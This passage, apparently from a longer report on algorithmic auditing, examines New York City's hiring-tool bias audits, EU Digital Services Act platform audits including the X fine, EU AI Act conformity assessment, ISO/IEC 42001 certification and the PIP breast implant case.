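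The sample came mainly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent by email. But before drawing the sample, the researchers had added to their list employers they already knew had posted audits, which probably raised the rate.

These low numbers don't prove that employers broke the law. An employer with no posted audit may not use such software, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its software, or may have commissioned an audit and hidden the result. Outsiders can't tell which is true, a situation that Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law did not apply to them.

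There is some evidence that employers hid unfavorable audits. For *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with the law. According to Wright and colleagues, several of the audit providers interviewed had clients who paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post it. Interviewees also thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall short of the four-fifths rule. Yet only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the reports the students found were below the rule's threshold of 0.8. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began.

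An employer's lawyer could easily recommend this. A posted ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a discrimination suit, while the fine for one continuous violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year. The fine may still be the larger danger, since the EEOC's 2023 settlement over the software that rejected older applicants was for $365,000. But an employer only has to worry about a fine if the city is likely to impose one.

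### What the auditors described

The people Groves and colleagues interviewed mostly liked the law's aim but thought it worked badly. Those who had followed its drafting said software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the definition of a covered tool. The public comments on the rule fit that account. Civil society groups wanted to drop the "substantially assist" test, but industry wanted to keep it, and the test stayed.

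Data was also hard to get. The employer has the legal duty but the vendor often holds the records, and vendors worried about exposing their product. One auditor recalled having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor to get what the audit needed. The same auditor said the guidance on sampling was so thin that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick rows with excellent results. The city forbids auditors to guess applicants' race or sex, but interviewees said guessing from names happened. One client had no data on gender and assumed an even split because the American population has one.

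The interviewees disagreed about what an auditor is. Some felt that an independent auditor could not advise a client on how to fix a problem, while others sold that advice. Two pointed out that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. New York's rule has no such ban, but it disqualifies anyone who helped to build, distribute or use the tool, who works for the employer or vendor, or who has a financial interest in either. The city doesn't license or approve auditors, and some early audits came from another department of the employer, which the rule excludes.

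The researchers invited 42 people and interviewed 16, and not every firm with a published audit took part. The interviews are good evidence that these problems occurred, but they can't show how common they were.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (2025) is the fullest study of the documents. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched from July 2023 to November 2024 and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, posted by 31 employers and vendors. About 2% of the Fortune 500 had posted one.

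In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This figure is closer to nine in 386 than it seems, because a full audit has 23 ratios, one for each of two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the fourteen combinations. If each ratio had a 9 in 386 chance of being low, independently of the others, about 42% of full audits would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios are probably chance results in small groups. None came from comparing men with women overall, and in 59% of the sets of results with a low ratio, Gerchick and colleagues saw no clear pattern in which group did worse. In the other 41%, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of the rate for a White group, which is harder to attribute to chance.

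Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. The auditor leaves these people out of the calculation. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that everyone with missing data belonged to a single group. If a tool selected *s* of the *a* known applicants in that group, and *m* applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate would then lie between *s*/(*a* + *m*) and (*s* + *m*)/(*a* + *m*).

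If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the sex of another 50 applicants is unknown, the reported ratio for women is 1.0. If all 50 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 40/150, or 27%, and the ratio would be 0.67. If all 50 were women and the tool selected them, the ratio would be 1.5. Under such extreme assumptions, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could be below 0.8. Under the more plausible assumption that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure would be 28%, which still leaves a lot of doubt about the reported ratios.

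Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rule permits "test data" when an employer has too little historical data, and DCWP has set no standard for such data. Auditors used test data in 16% of the reports. In one, a random number generator produced the applicants' scores, so the audit measured the generator more than the hiring tool. In another, the test data gave every group the same selection rate.

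The researchers also found identical results in reports posted by different employers. Reports from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools from the vendor HireVue seemed to share some underlying calculations. Pooling, which the rules allow, could explain this, but a reader of Pfizer's report would have trouble telling how much of it was about Pfizer.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city

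In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local government, published an audit of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that the enforcement was ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the Comptroller's staff placed test calls to 311, the city's helpline, to complain about hiring software. The helpline misrouted 75% of the calls, which never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that a helpline worker told one tester to take her complaint to the employer she was complaining about. They wrote the article for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and produced the HireVue reports with matching results.

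The Comptroller's staff also re-examined 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and public posting. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or asked the city's technology office for help.

The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had made of employers with published audits. The review therefore covered only employers that had at least tried to comply.

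DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that it lacked resources. The lack of evidence isn't very reassuring, because the department received few complaints and the helpline for making them lost most of the test calls. DCWP fully accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations, including better handling of complaints and closer reviews of audits. It declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate fully the 17 problems that the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. According to Timko and Schmidt, the Comptroller disagreed and said that DCWP could do so but rarely did.

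Here an auditor checks the tool, the city checks the auditor, and the state checks the city, which is the regress Power describes. But the Comptroller's audit was not a ritual in his sense, because the staff called the helpline rather than reading its procedures, and redid the reviews rather than confirming that somebody had signed them. The report embarrassed the department and led to some promises.

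### Changes in 2026

The core duties were the same in August 2026, when the lawyers Cunningham and Witt described them in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). They told employers not to mistake quiet enforcement for low risk, because the city could quickly tighten enforcement if it followed the Comptroller's recommendations. The City Council has also ordered a study and a public report on how algorithmic tools and automated employment decision tools affect employees (New York City Council, *Local Law No. 25*, 2026).

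Other states have adopted only parts of New York City's approach. Since January 1, 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to notify employees when they use it. Its law sets a limit that New York's lacks, but doesn't require an annual audit. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, draws on New York's but replaces the audit with more detailed notices. It also lets courts consider evidence of anti-bias testing in discrimination cases. This would give employers a reason to test and keep the results, whereas in New York posting results mostly creates legal risk. However, employers could also submit superficial tests as evidence.

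### The case for the law

Before 2023 there was no public record of how commercial hiring tools treated different groups. By late 2024 there were 116 audits, though they had faults. Researchers learned about the pooled data and missing demographics in these audits only because employers had to publish them. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the law was like a first pancake, which always comes out badly but has to be made before the later ones.

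Wright and colleagues also end up defending the law, despite their numbers. They think it works mainly by making employers consider what their software does and whether they need it. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York to comply. Some auditors reported that staff outside their clients' technical teams had started to feel entitled to a say in how the company used AI. One of these auditors described clients who went from denying a bad result to accepting it. These are real effects, though the evidence comes from one employer and a handful of auditors describing their own clients.

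The low count is also less damning if the law applies to few employers, which is possible because the definition is narrow and no tool on the market seems to replace human judgement completely. But that is an awkward defence of a law meant to protect applicants. A person may apply to two companies that use the same software, and only one may have had it audited, because the other gives the score slightly less weight.

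A commenter on the draft rule made the fairer point that nobody audits recruiters who reject a CV after a ten-second glance. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 might still be better than such a recruiter. The law doesn't require that comparison, so an applicant who reads an audit with poor results can't tell whether she would fare better with a human.

### Two kinds of failure

New York's choice of what the auditor checks is better than Power would have predicted. The auditor has to calculate what happened to applicants, whereas a certifier of the BS 5750 kind would have checked whether the employer had a written fairness policy. But the rules allow the calculation to use pooled data, invented applicants and a median score that the employer might not use as its cutoff, which can make it a less accurate measure of the risk of discrimination. The impact ratio has a known link to discrimination,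 but the law applies it only to sex, race and ethnicity.

The auditors are unlicensed private firms with paying clients. To their credit, they have published low ratios. One auditor also declared whether tools had "passed", even when most applicants' demographic data was missing, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had declared that a tool "failed". The law doesn't require any consequences for a poor result. Some companies have used their results as a mark of approval, and one vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit did not appear to give the number of applicants in each group.

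Most of the employers in the Cornell sample, though, posted no audit report. This is a failed ritual that gives the public hardly any reassurance, and it doesn't fit Power's thesis very well. He expected organisations to welcome an audit for the legitimacy it brings. In the earlier example of the hospital's referral system, an audit file protected the developer from blame, but in New York an honest audit can create blame, because a plaintiff's lawyer can use the published number. An employer that mainly fears blame may therefore prefer to stay outside the law's scope or leave the report unpublished.

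Part of the record supports Power's thesis. An audit of pooled or randomly generated data succeeds as a ritual when an employer posts it on time with every ratio above 0.8, even though nobody learns from it how that employer treats its applicants. Jin and colleagues, who studied the DNA software, cite the New York audits as ones that can comply with the law while assessing bias incompletely.

The two failures need different remedies. Fines and a public register would deal with missing audits, and most of what DCWP has promised is of this kind. But even if the city enforced the present rules perfectly, the employer with the ratio of 0.60 could still post 0.96. To change that, the city would have to require each employer's own figures, at the cut-off the employer actually uses, and decide what should happen when those figures are bad.

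## Independent audits of large online platforms in the EU

New York let each employer decide whether the audit law covered its software, but under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online services, the European Commission decides which platforms and search engines must be audited. It designates those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Article 37 requires each of them to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. Of the 25 services with this duty in 2025, 23 had published a report by December.

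The audit covers dozens of duties. Some are concrete, such as confirming receipt when a user reports an illegal post, but others are very broad. Article 34 requires a platform to assess the "systemic risks" that its service creates for elections, fundamental rights, public health and children, among other things. This includes risks from its recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what each user sees. Article 35 requires the platform to reduce these systemic risks.

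### How the audit works

The platform chooses the auditor. The auditor may not sell the platform other services related to the audited matters in the twelve months before or after the audit. It also may not charge a fee that depends on the result, or do DSA audits for the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But a firm that audits the platform's accounts may also do its DSA audit. Terzis and colleagues point out that the Commission added this permission after publishing its first draft of the detailed rules.

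The platform gives the auditor its own benchmarks for compliance, such as how many hours it counts as "prompt". The auditor then reaches a conclusion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" on each duty. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor may decline to reach a conclusion on a duty if she explains why.

The auditor recommends improvements unless a conclusion is plainly positive. The platform must then report how it will carry them out, or justify its refusal. It has three months to publish the audit and may redact confidential parts. An unfavorable audit carries no penalty in itself, but the Commission can investigate a platform and fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

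### Who did the audits and what they concluded

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews all 19 audits in the first round, which the platforms published in late 2024. Three of the "Big Four" accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of them. X hired the consultancy FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired a small firm, Holistic AI. Many of the big firms already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press.

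KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the conclusions from the two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it has an interest in how the audits look.

| Conclusion on individual duties | 2024 round | 2025 round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, auditors gave 19 of the 23 platforms a negative overall opinion, though a single failed duty is enough for one.

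The improvement in the table is also hard to interpret, because the percentages leave out duties on which the auditor reached no conclusion. Suppose an auditor judges 100 duties and finds that a platform fails 11. If she reaches no conclusion on six of those 11 the next year, she will report 5 failures out of 94, or about 5%, even though the platform has changed nothing. Nobody has worked out how much of the actual decline is due to this, but missing conclusions were common from the start. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2025) found that nine of the 19 platforms had more than one duty without an opinion.

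Auditors were toughest on platforms' duty to tell people who report illegal content promptly what they decided and how to challenge the decision. In the second round, 43% of the conclusions on this duty were negative, up from 15%. On the duty to assess systemic risks, only 5% were negative, while 45% were positive with comments, 32% were positive, and auditors reached no conclusion in 18% of cases. Auditors can look up whether a notice went out on time, but to fail a risk assessment they need a view of what a good one would contain.

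### Whose definition of compliance

Most auditors avoided taking such a view. Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, found that EY's audit of Facebook copied the text of the law as its criteria and added the "management's definition" of vague terms where one was available. For example, Facebook defined "timely" handling of complaints as 72 hours and "frequently" posting illegal content as seven violations in a year, after which penalties start with a 24-hour block. EY's contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, ruled out opinions on legal interpretation. In YouTube's audit, Google is similarly responsible for "making legal interpretations and developing operational benchmarks".

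An auditor who accepts these definitions is mostly checking whether the platform follows its own rules, much as a BS 5750 certifier did in a factory. Holznagel concedes that the Commission's rules are ambiguous, since they require auditors to define their criteria using information that includes the platform's benchmarks. He argues that this can only mean using compatible measurements, because Article 37 requires an assessment of compliance with the law. That seems right, since a platform could otherwise pass more easily by setting lower benchmarks.

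The choice of criteria affects what an auditor notices. Article 38 requires platforms to offer a version of their recommendations that doesn't rely on profiling the user. Campaigners had complained that this setting did not stay on in Facebook and Instagram. EY's audits did not raise the problem, and Holznagel suspects this was because EY had never asked whether the law requires an effective choice.

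The auditors mostly checked procedures when they examined systemic risk. A platform must do an extra risk assessment before it launches a feature likely to have a critical impact on systemic risks. Albert found at least three audits, of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search, that recommended clearer policies on when to do one, but none of them identified a feature that should have had one. EY inspected YouTube's criteria for scoring risks, but Holznagel could not tell whether EY had questioned them. EY also wrote that it gave no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in other audits.

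In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok on three duties concerning recommendations and targeted advertising. They found inconsistent methods and little technical depth. They propose that auditors create accounts that behave like real users, including children, and record what the platform shows those accounts. TikTok tells users why it recommended a video, and an auditor who only read these explanations would have no reason to doubt them. But research they cite found that TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything.

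### No opinion during an investigation

In the first round of audits, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's, because the Commission was investigating compliance with those duties. The auditors reasoned that the Commission might hold evidence they had not seen. The European Contact Group, an industry body that includes the big firms, had published guidance supporting this approach.

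The reasoning is weak. An auditor can never rule out that somebody else knows more, and EY wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. Holznagel found no provision in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip a duty because of an investigation. Albert suspects that the firms fear liability if they approve something the Commission later condemns. This would be secondary risk in Power's sense. Skipping these duties leaves the public without an auditor's opinion on the ones the Commission has most reason to doubt.

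### What X's auditors said and what the Commission found

On December 5, 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the DSA. The decision lets readers compare an audit with a regulator's findings on the same duties. FTI's *Independent Audit* (2024) of X and *X’s Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) by BDO, the accounting firm that replaced FTI, both came before the decision.

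| Duty | FTI, 2024 | BDO, 2025 | Commission, December 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Avoid deceptive design | X's controls are insufficient | No opinion | Breach: the paid blue checkmark misleads users |
| Keep a public, searchable archive of ads | X complies, but the archive may be impractical to use | No opinion | Breach: the archive is incomplete and hard to search |
| Give researchers access to public data | The summary covers only access on official request, which nobody had yet requested | No opinion | Breach: X restricted access in several ways |

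FTI's findings were closest to the Commission's on deceptive design. But in its summary, FTI criticised X for lacking a proper procedure to spot manipulative features, whereas the Commission objected to a particular feature, the checkmark. Users could buy it, and others took it as a sign that X had verified the account.

FTI and the European Commission disagreed most clearly about the ad archive. FTI concluded that the archive contained everything the law requires, including the content of each ad. According to the Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), the content was missing, and many ads were not in the archive at all. The Commission relied on a study by Paul Bouchaud, who collected 31,362 ads that X had shown to 151 users in France. He searched the archive for 11,045 of them, from some of the largest advertisers, and found 52%. He had excluded one advertiser whose ads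 were all missing, and including it would lower the figure to about 47%. In a random sample of 250 ads, he found 58%.

FTI's auditors had noticed some of the problems. They wrote that the search results were "overly challenging for the average user", and they got an error message when they tested the automated access that the law requires. They still concluded that X complied. X then used the audit's conclusions in its defence, and the Commission used the auditors' criticisms against X. The tests were more useful than the conclusion, and the public learned about them only because X had to publish the audit.

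FTI also gave X negative conclusions on systemic risk, the only ones any platform received in the first round. X refused to carry out the accompanying recommendations, citing the investigation and uncertainty about the law, and then hired BDO, which audited 75 duties for the year to June 2025. BDO gave no opinion on the ten duties under investigation and checked only the design of X's processes for another 14 that had not come up in practice. It rated the other 51 positive or positive with comments, so it failed X on none. The Commission fined X five months after the audited year ended.

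Albert thinks X replaced FTI with an auditor it could expect to withhold opinions. The sequence of events is consistent with that but doesn't prove a motive, and some other EU laws require companies to change auditors regularly.

This is only one decision. The Commission had sent X its preliminary findings in July 2024, before either auditor finished, so BDO could have used them to guide its tests of the three duties. Instead, BDO wrote that it lacked sufficient documentation of the reasons for the proceedings.

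TikTok's case allows a more limited comparison because it ended in a settlement, so there is no final ruling to compare with an audit opinion. KPMG's first audit gave no conclusion on whether TikTok's ad archive met the law's main requirement. The Commission investigated the archive and closed the case without a fine, which the law firm Slaughter and May attributes to TikTok's agreement to make design changes. The promised changes include a public archive with more detailed data on each ad, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Here too, the pressure to change came from the regulator rather than the auditor.

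### Who gains from the audits

Terzis and colleagues predicted much of this before any platform had published an audit. They expected the Big Four to gain the most, because the law creates yearly demand for the standardised assurance these firms already sell. In their account, the founders of firms that became Deloitte and PwC helped write an 1868 British railway law requiring a kind of bookkeeping they specialised in, and then became major railway auditors. The big firms have supported many laws that require audits but resisted laws about how to do them.

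Platforms also benefit from writing the first draft of the benchmarks. An auditor who thinks a benchmark is weak will probably give a "positive with comments" opinion, and a platform that dislikes an auditor's benchmarks can look for another auditor. Terzis and colleagues also worried that the rule letting auditors decline to reach a conclusion was a "pressure valve" for avoiding the hardest social questions.

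They were largely right about the firms, the benchmarks and the missing conclusions, but too pessimistic in doubting that a firm like EY would readily publish a negative finding about Meta's or Google's recommender systems. Meta's own account of its first audits (Meta, 2024) lists five findings, one of which is that Facebook Dating had not let users turn off recommendations based on their activity. The problem was narrow, and Meta had fixed it by the time it published the account. Wikipedia had no negative conclusions in the first round but the highest share of any platform in the second, apparently from the same auditor. KPMG's method may exaggerate this, because the auditor gave one opinion for each article of the law and KPMG applied it to every duty in the article.

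The best argument for the audits is that they give regulators and researchers leads. Before 2024, outsiders did not know that Facebook gave itself 72 hours to handle a complaint, and they can now argue that this is too long. According to Scott's *Assessing What an EU Report Says About Systemic Risks* (2025), the Commission and national regulators spent a year searching the first audits and risk assessments for recurring risks. The X decision shows that such leads can become evidence.

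The campaign group Liberties, however, compared the two rounds of risk assessments and found no meaningful change in how platforms deal with threats to elections and public debate. Redactions can also hide useful information. Agence Europe reports that the European Ombudsman found maladministration in the Commission's refusal to release a report on X's compliance, parts of which X had blacked out.

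### The five signs in the platform audits

What the auditors check depends on the duty. In the first round, they used some direct testing for about 80% of the duties and relied only on the platform's internal controls for the rest. This counts against Power's view of auditing as "control of control". But KPMG explains that many controls were too immature to rely on, and it advises platforms to strengthen them and improve their "auditability". If platforms follow this advice, later auditors may do less direct testing. For systemic risk, where the danger is greatest, auditors already look mainly at procedures.

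The criteria come largely from the platforms, which is probably the most serious weakness. FTI showed that an auditor can choose its own criteria. It ran readability tests to decide whether X's terms were clear, and it published the standard it used. But readability is much easier to measure than a risk to an election, and no auditor has proposed a comparable test for election risk.

The auditors depend on the platforms for their fees, and Hartmann and colleagues would not call them third parties. The auditors do, however, report negative findings about concrete duties. BDO's report contains the kind of defensive wording that Power predicted, since the firm accepts no responsibility to anyone but X for its opinions.

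Adverse findings have had mixed consequences. Meta fixed the problem in Facebook Dating, while X rejected its auditor's advice on systemic risk and was not penalised. In 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to repair its ad archive and open its data to researchers, on terms stricter than those of Article 37. An independent auditor will check the changes, and X must carry out any recommendations in full.

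In its defence, X treated an audit as proof of compliance, as Power would expect. The defence failed because the Commission read the auditors' tests as well as their conclusions and also had Bouchaud's count of the missing ads.

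## Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The DSA audits examine services that millions of people already use, whereas the AI Act, which the European Union (2024) adopted two years after the DSA, requires a check before sale. The provider, the company that develops a "high-risk" AI system and sells it under its own name, must put the system through conformity assessment. This procedure comes from European product safety law and ends with the CE mark, which also appears on toys and pacemakers. For most high-risk systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself.

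No provider has had to do this yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to hiring software and other systems that the Act lists by use, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. So there are no published assessments yet, unlike in New York. But European medical device law has used much the same procedure for decades, and one of its failures, the PIP breast implants, led to years of litigation over what an assessor has to check.

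### Who does the assessment

| Kind of system | Who assesses it before sale |
| --- | --- |
| Hiring, education, credit, policing and most other listed uses | The provider |
| Biometrics, such as remote face recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied harmonised standards; otherwise a notified body |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, often a notified body |

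A notified body is a private organisation that an EU state has designated to carry out conformity assessments. The provider can choose any notified body designated for its kind of system. If the police or immigration authorities will use a biometric system, a public authority takes the notified body's place. The hospital's referral system would probably count as a medical device and go to a notified body.

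EU lawmakers let providers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves because professional certifiers had little experience with this kind of risk, and they described the choice as suitable for an initial phase. The reason is fair, since an outside assessor who doesn't understand hiring software would add cost and a false sense of security. But job applicants are left to rely on the vendor's opinion of its own product. Hartmann and colleagues class the Act's conformity assessments as internal audits without independence, and point out that the Act gives outside researchers no access to data or models, whereas the Digital Services Act does.

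### A CV-sorting tool, step by step

A tool that ranks job applicants by their CVs falls under the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring. The Act exempts some listed systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, but never ones that profile people, as this tool does. Most of the duties fall on the vendor, unlike in New York, and they apply wherever the vendor is based (see the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, 2026).

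The firm starts with risk management. It lists the ways the tool could harm applicants, such as marking down women who took a career break. It then reduces those risks and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It has to test the tool against measures and thresholds that it set beforehand. It might require women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's, a figure the Act does not specify, and then find that the tool selects 27% of women and 30% of men, a ratio of 0.90.

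The firm then writes the technical documentation, which covers the tool's design, training data, test results, accuracy for particular groups and arrangements for human oversight. The firm also needs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for tasks such as testing, handling data, reporting incidents and assigning responsibilities. The Omnibus lets small and medium-sized firms simplify parts of both.

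For the assessment itself, someone at the firm follows Annex VI of the Act, which has three checks:

1. The quality management system meets the Act's requirements.
2. The technical documentation shows that the tool meets the requirements for high-risk systems.
3. The way the firm designed the tool, and its plan for monitoring it after sale, match the documentation.

Only the second check in Annex VI is about the tool itself, and the assessor can do it by reading the technical documentation. Annex VI doesn't require a new test of the tool, or an assessor who had no part in building it.

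The firm signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the tool in an EU database. It must keep the declaration and the documentation for ten years. An employer who sees the mark could easily assume that an outsider has approved the tool. A notified body's identification number appears beside the mark only when that body has taken part, so the CV tool would have no number.

After the sale, the firm has to monitor how the tool performs and report serious incidents. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but the firm is the first to decide whether a change is substantial.

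A firm selling remote face recognition might have to follow Annex VII instead. A notified body would examine its quality management system and technical documentation, with full access to the training and test data. BSI (2026), a standards and certification company, reminded providers in a webinar that a notified body dissatisfied with the provider's tests must carry out adequate tests itself. The body can demand access to the model's internal parameters only after other reasonable means have failed. It later audits the quality management system periodically and may choose to test the product again during these audits.

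Mökander distinguishes technology-oriented audits, which examine what a system does, from process-oriented audits, which examine how its provider is organised, and argues that an effective procedure needs both. The text of the AI Act provides for both. The thresholds, the test data and the notified body's own tests concern the product. The quality management system and the periodic audits are closer to what Power called the control of control. The Omnibus added more of this kind of control by requiring an assessment of the quality management system for AI in regulated products too.

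### Standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but doesn't define what is appropriate for a CV-sorting tool. Harmonised standards are supposed to fill such gaps. The European Commission asks European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write them. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then reviews whether each standard reflects the law and, if so, submits it for citation in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, but only with the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority that doubts the provider's compliance with those requirements has to show what is wrong.

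The first standard written for the Act is EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a standard for quality management systems in any sector. It gained legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. In *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, CEN-CENELEC praises it for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". Power would recognise this as a description of auditability. The standard on risk management was still a draft open for comment in May 2026, according to CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

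The CV firm can therefore already get a presumption that it is well organised, but not yet one that its tool treats applicants fairly. This order is understandable, because experts can agree much sooner on what a quality manual should contain than on how accurate a ranking of people should be. But firms may put most of their effort into what they can get certified first.

The late standards were also one of the main reasons for the postponement, along with member states' slowness in setting up authorities. A system on sale before the new date stays outside the high-risk rules until its design changes significantly, and one unit sold in time exempts all later units of the same type. The delay therefore gives the CV firm a reason to launch in November 2027 and to call its later updates minor. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

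### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

Many AI companies already advertise another certificate, for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023. The standard sets requirements for a company's AI management system, including its policies, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews by senior managers. The company sets its own objectives, picks from a list of controls, and explains why it left any out. A certification body reads the company's documents, interviews staff to find out whether they follow what the documents say, and returns every year. The certificate normally lasts three years.

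This is the same loop as the hospital's, except that the company gets a certificate for running it properly. A customer can learn something from the certificate, because a company that doesn't know who is responsible for its models, or has no record of their known faults, should fail.

The certificate doesn't give a model's error rate or show that anyone outside the company tested the model. Two CV firms could hold the same certificate while their tools had impact ratios of 0.95 and 0.60, provided the second firm had recorded the disparity, put a manager in charge of it and accepted the risk. A certificate can also stay valid after the company replaces the models it was selling when the auditor visited. Anthropic, for example, announced its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in January 2025 and has released several generations of models since. At the yearly audits, the auditor checks whether the management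 system still works but doesn't have to test each new model.

Complying with ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. Adam Leon Smith reports in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that the AI Office, the Commission's unit for enforcing parts of the Act, said in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the law. One difference is that ISO's management standards define risk in relation to an organisation's objectives, while the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. This is close to Power's distinction between secondary and primary risk, although ISO/IEC 42001 also requires companies to assess how their systems affect people.

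Management systems can still be useful, and there is some evidence that certified workplaces are safer. But it is a mistake to treat a company's certificate as a test result for its product, and the PIP case shows that this mistake can cause serious harm.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, made silicone breast implants and sold them to several hundred thousand women in dozens of countries. European law required PIP to use a notified body, and it chose TÜV Rheinland, a German testing company. TÜV approved PIP's quality system and later its design file, which specified a medical-grade gel. But PIP filled many of the implants with a cheaper gel that it made from industrial silicone.

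TÜV's inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. Jean-Claude Mas, PIP's founder, later told French police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the inspectors. In that time TÜV neither examined PIP's business records nor had an implant tested. French surgeons eventually noticed that many of the implants were rupturing. The French medical devices regulator inspected the factory in March 2010, found the unapproved silicone and took the implants off the market. A British expert review concluded in 2012 that the implants ruptured at least twice as often as other brands, but found no evidence that the gel was toxic. In 2013 a court in Marseille sentenced Mas to four years in prison for fraud.

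TÜV said, correctly, that PIP had deceived it too. But the audit relied on documents and factory premises that PIP had prepared for it, so it was least effective against a manufacturer willing to lie.

Comparing purchases with sales might have exposed the fraud. To use invented numbers, a factory that sells 100,000 implants a year, each holding 300 grams of gel, needs 30 tonnes of gel. If its invoices show only 8 tonnes of approved gel, that is enough for fewer than 27,000 implants, and the inspector should ask what is in the others.

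An AI provider could do something similar more easily. The CV firm could document its tests on one model and then serve its customers with a cheaper one, with no physical materials to hide. An auditor who read the quality manual would find nothing wrong. To detect the switch, she would have to send test CVs to the live service and compare the results with the documented ones, or check what the firm pays its model supplier.

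### What the courts decided

PIP went into liquidation, so patients sued TÜV. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She asked for €40,000 and argued that TÜV would have discovered the fraud if it had looked at delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body.

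In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the EU court held that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court also held that notified bodies are meant to protect patients, but left the conditions for compensation to national law.

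This reading of the old directive was defensible, since its text allowed unannounced visits without requiring them. But it gave notified bodies worried about lawsuits a reason not to look closely, because an inspector who never checks the invoices is less likely to find evidence that would oblige her to do more.

Schmitt lost in June 2017 because the German court found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious. Later rulings were less favourable to TÜV. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court held that a notified body can owe damages to patients if it breaches its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. In France, the highest civil court overturned a judgment in TÜV's favour in 2018. The Paris appeal court found TÜV negligent over the same eight visits in 2021, more than a decade after the fraud came to light.

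### How the EU tightened device law

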